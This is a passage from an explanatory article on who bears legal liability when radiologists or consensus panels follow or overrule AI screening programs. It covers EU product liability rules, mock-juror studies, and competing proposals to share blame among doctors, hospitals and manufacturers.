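Manufacturers also remain responsible for their updates. A manufacturer can generally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale, but not if the defect came from software, an update or a missing safety update that was still under its control.

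A hospital may count as a manufacturer if it develops its own program, or if it substantially modifies someone else's without the maker's consent and puts the result into service. Changing a local threshold, like those the London researchers set for each centre, could count as such a modification. A hospital in the EU that did this on its own might take on some of the manufacturer's liability, depending on how much the change altered the risk.

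Two rules carried over from 1985 matter when human and software errors together harm a patient. The manufacturer can't pay the patient less because a doctor's error contributed to the harm, though it may be able to recover some of the money from the hospital under national law. It also can't limit its liability to her by contract. A licence that leaves every final decision to doctors therefore doesn't block her claim, but the program's labelling and instructions do affect how much safety she was entitled to expect.

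The new directive won't help in the overruled case, because a program that correctly flagged the cancer wasn't defective. Products on the market before 9 December stay under the 1985 rules. National law still governs negligence claims against readers and hospitals. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made some of those claims easier to prove, but withdrew it.

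### Has a court decided a comparable case?

No published judgment appears to settle who is liable when a reader or panel overrules an image-reading program, or follows it and misses a finding. Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* that experts say radiology has few precedents on AI. Part of the reason is that most malpractice claims settle privately and the rest take years, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*.

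The closest case is from Alabama, although it involved neither image reading nor a consensus panel. A clinic had licensed a heart-screening program from HeartWise. After Josh Sampson died of a heart rhythm disturbance linked to a congenital condition, Alicia Sampson sued the clinic, two doctors and HeartWise. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, reports that HeartWise escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors.

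In 2023, the Alabama Supreme Court revived a fraud claim against HeartWise because there was substantial evidence for it, according to Justia's *Alabama Supreme Court Opinion Summaries*. It also revived the negligence claims against the clinic and the doctors because nobody had properly put those claims before the lower court. The ruling gives little guidance on what doctors should do when a program's output conflicts with their own judgment.

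### How mock jurors assign blame

Because there are so few real cases, researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented ones. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues wrote two about a radiologist reading a CT scan. In one, the radiologist missed a brain bleed and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In the other, the radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died.

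Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes how researchers randomly assigned participants to five versions of the experiment. One version left out AI, and the other four varied what the AI had found and whether participants learned its error rate. When the AI had flagged the abnormality and the radiologist had not, 72.9% of participants sided with the patient in the brain-bleed case and 78.7% in the cancer case. Fewer did so when the AI had also missed the abnormality or when they learned the AI's error rate.

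Which error rate jurors hear could matter a great deal. Berz gives the example of a test that catches 90% of breast cancers and wrongly flags 9% of healthy women. Even with those rates, if 1% of the women tested have cancer, only about one flagged woman in 11 does. In an arbitration case, the most relevant figure is the share of flags raised by the AI alone that lead to a cancer diagnosis, which was only about 1% in ScreenTrustCAD. Jurors who know this would probably find it easier to understand why a careful panel dismissed a flag.

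The second experiment tested whether participants judged a radiologist differently for reading a scan both before and after seeing the AI output, rather than only after. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes a 50-year-old who went to an emergency department with acute neurological symptoms. The AI correctly flagged the brain scan, but the radiologist saw no bleeding, and the patient received a blood-thinning drug and suffered brain damage. Of the 142 participants told that the radiologist had read the scan only after seeing the AI output, 106 (74.7%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of the 140 (52.9%) told that the radiologist had read it both before and after.

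The difference is large and unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0002), though more than half of the participants still blamed the second radiologist. That radiologist had both looked twice and formed an opinion before seeing the AI output, and either could explain the difference. A radiologist who looked twice with the AI's mark on the screen might be blamed more. The participants also heard nothing about how careful the first reading was, so a quick glance done for the record might have impressed them just as much.

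All these jurors gave individual judgments after reading a short summary, whereas real juries hear expert witnesses and deliberate. The scenarios also had a single radiologist, but an arbiter who overrules the AI often has at least one colleague who also saw nothing suspicious. That might reduce blame, or jurors might conclude that two people had ignored a correct warning.

### Would medical experts be more forgiving?

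In England, judges rather than juries decide such cases, and German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint. To see whether experts judge differently, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated a 2021 American experiment with 1,202 members of the US public, 1,358 members of the German public and 248 German physicians.

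Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor accepted or rejected an AI system's advice on her chemotherapy dose. The dose she received was either standard or nonstandard, and in every version it harmed her. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The table groups the average ratings by the dose the patient received.

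| | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Nonstandard dose, AI agreed | Nonstandard dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US public | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German public | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints the 6.07 as 60.07, which is impossible on this scale.)

Among Americans, contradicting the AI lowered the rating by 0.42 points whichever dose the doctor chose. German physicians were more lenient overall, but they still rated a nonstandard dose 0.76 points lower if the doctor had chosen it against the AI's advice. For the standard dose, the gap was 0.24 points and could be due to chance. Replacing jurors with experts therefore doesn't seem to remove the penalty for disagreeing with the AI, at least when the doctor also departs from usual practice.

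Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law need not discourage doctors from using AI. This is reassuring for a doctor who wants to follow AI advice, but less so for an arbiter who must decide when to reject it. Choosing a drug dose is also quite different from judging a faint shadow, so the effect may not be the same size for both.

### Why an arbiter might defer

A healthy woman who is recalled faces some worry and further tests but is unlikely to sue, while an arbiter who overrules a correct AI flag may be taken to court. Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, told Penn State that such biases give radiologists an incentive not to disagree with AI, and that patients undergo unnecessary follow-up as a result.

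Fear of being sued could lead an arbiter to recall patients at a lower chance of cancer. Let *h* be the harm of a needless recall and *b* the harm of dismissing a cancer. Recall is worthwhile if the chance of cancer is above *h*/(*h* + *b*). If a service considers a dismissed cancer 24 times as bad as a needless recall (an invented ratio), the cutoff is 1/25, or 4%. If fear makes the arbiter count the dismissed cancer double, the cutoff falls to 1/49, or about 2%.

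In London, when the arbiters overruled an AI flag, the woman had cancer in 3.9% of cases. The average overruled case would therefore fall just below the first cutoff and well above the second. If the arbiters had accepted every AI flag, the recall rate in the AI arm would have risen from about 4% to 9%, and about 2,300 more healthy women would have gone to the clinic.

Readers run less legal risk when they agree with a program that marks nothing than when they contradict a flag, because jurors are more forgiving when the AI missed the abnormality too. The lack of a flag makes readers less likely to find a cancer, but it may also make them less likely to be blamed for missing it.

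The panels studied so far show little sign of this. Arbiters in Stockholm, London and Aberdeen dismissed most of the flags raised only by AI. But none of them faced an American jury, and the London decisions affected no patients. Their behaviour could also change after the first widely reported verdict against someone who overruled a program.

### Blame without control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator nearest to a failure in an automated system can similarly absorb the blame, even if they had little control over it, which protects the technology and its makers. Tom Lawton and colleagues also warn that clinicians may become "liability sinks" for AI.

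Johns Hopkins researchers quoted by Bettelheim found in surveys of public opinion that people consistently held physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. They argue that "responsibility unduly shifts to the human operator" because people think the operator controls the technology.

Whether it is fair to blame someone for a wrong final decision depends on how much control they had over it. Aberdeen's senior readers had real control over the flags they reviewed, so holding them responsible for a careless dismissal seems fair. Blaming a pathologist in a liver trial for a one-point error would be much harder to justify, because the two-point rule doesn't let the pathologist reject it.

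The best argument for naming a decision-maker is that someone must then explain the decision to the patient. She can ask the arbiter why a spot looked harmless and complain to a professional regulator if the answer is poor. Her lawyer can question the arbiter without first obtaining the program's code. An arbiter who expects to answer for a decision also has a reason to look carefully. If responsibility were spread across a software company, a hospital and several readers, each could blame the others while the patient waited for compensation.

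A service can keep these benefits without making the arbiter pay for everything that goes wrong. It can name the person who has to explain a decision and still make the hospital or manufacturer pay. The arbiter remains under some pressure, since a complaint or public trial can damage a career even if someone else pays.

### Who should pay?

Brian Anderson of the Coalition for Health AI says in Tanner (2026), *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*, that in most US states the health provider remains liable when an AI tool contributes to harm. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European survey in which 41% of radiologists expected the radiologist to bear legal responsibility for a bad outcome from an AI system, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

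Proposals for changing this differ in what happens to an arbiter who disagrees with the AI.

| Proposal | Who pays if the arbiter follows wrong AI advice | Who pays if the arbiter overrules correct AI advice | Likely pressure on the arbiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect doctors who use AI as intended | Manufacturer, or the hospital if it required the AI | Arbiter or hospital | Strongly towards the AI |
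| Make manufacturers pay for defects | Manufacturer, if the program was defective | Arbiter or hospital | Somewhat towards the AI |
| Make hospitals answer for software as well as staff | Hospital | Hospital | Little, unless the hospital adds its own |
| Divide liability by control | Several parties | Mostly arbiter and hospital | Depends on the shares |
| Compensate without proof of fault | A fund or insurer | A fund or insurer | Little |

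The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' group, wants legislation to protect physicians when AI products injure patients despite being used as intended. In November 2026 it also called for AI companies to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations, Bettelheim reports. Hospitals and others that require the use of a particular product would be responsible for its harmful errors. The AMA's principle is that liability should fall on whoever can best understand and prevent the harm. Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the framework also targets indemnification clauses in contracts, which determine whether a vendor or its customer covers a loss.

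The principle is reasonable, but such a shield could make it even safer for arbiters to defer to the AI. An arbiter who accepts wrong advice could blame the product for the harm, but one who overrules correct advice could not, because the product worked. Lawmakers could avoid this by protecting any reasonable, documented decision, whether it follows the advice or overrules it.

Manufacturer liability has a similar gap, which could affect how the software is set. A company that has to pay for missed cancers but not for false alarms has a reason to lower the software's threshold for flagging a case. Panels would then need to overrule more false flags. Rules that also count excessive false alarms as poor performance would reduce this incentive. Hospitals generally want vendors to monitor how well their systems perform, while AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, opposes monitoring duties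 that don't account for a product's actual risk.

Hospital liability seems to suit consensus review better. The hospital chooses the program and decides when readers see its output and how much time they have. It also pays for both kinds of error, through clinic appointments for healthy women and compensation for missed cancers. Berz mentions a proposal to extend vicarious liability to AI by statute, so that a woman could claim against the hospital whether the second reader was a person or a program. The hospital might still put pressure on arbiters, for example if its insurer questioned every overruled flag, so it would have to review accepted flags in the same way.

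Dividing liability by each party's control over the risk sounds fairest, but a court would have to decide how much of a missed cancer was due to the threshold, the missing explanation and the arbiter's haste. Philipp Hacker and Matthias Holweg have proposed a version of this approach for companies that build and modify AI models, and Utah is considering shared liability for medical AI. The patient could avoid waiting for the court to divide the blame if the law let her recover the full amount from one party, which would then claim shares from the others. The EU already allows this among manufacturers and other businesses liable for the same defective product.

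Compensation without proof of fault would remove the question from her claim. Sweden comes close to this with patient insurance that covers many avoidable injuries without proof of negligence. ScreenTrustCAD's panels worked under that system, though nobody has tested whether the insurance made them more willing to overrule the AI. Berz considers no-fault schemes worth exploring where nobody can tell who caused the harm. Such a scheme could pay the woman in both scenarios, but the hospital would still need audits to find out whether its arbiters were dismissing too many correct flags or its readers were trusting the program too much.
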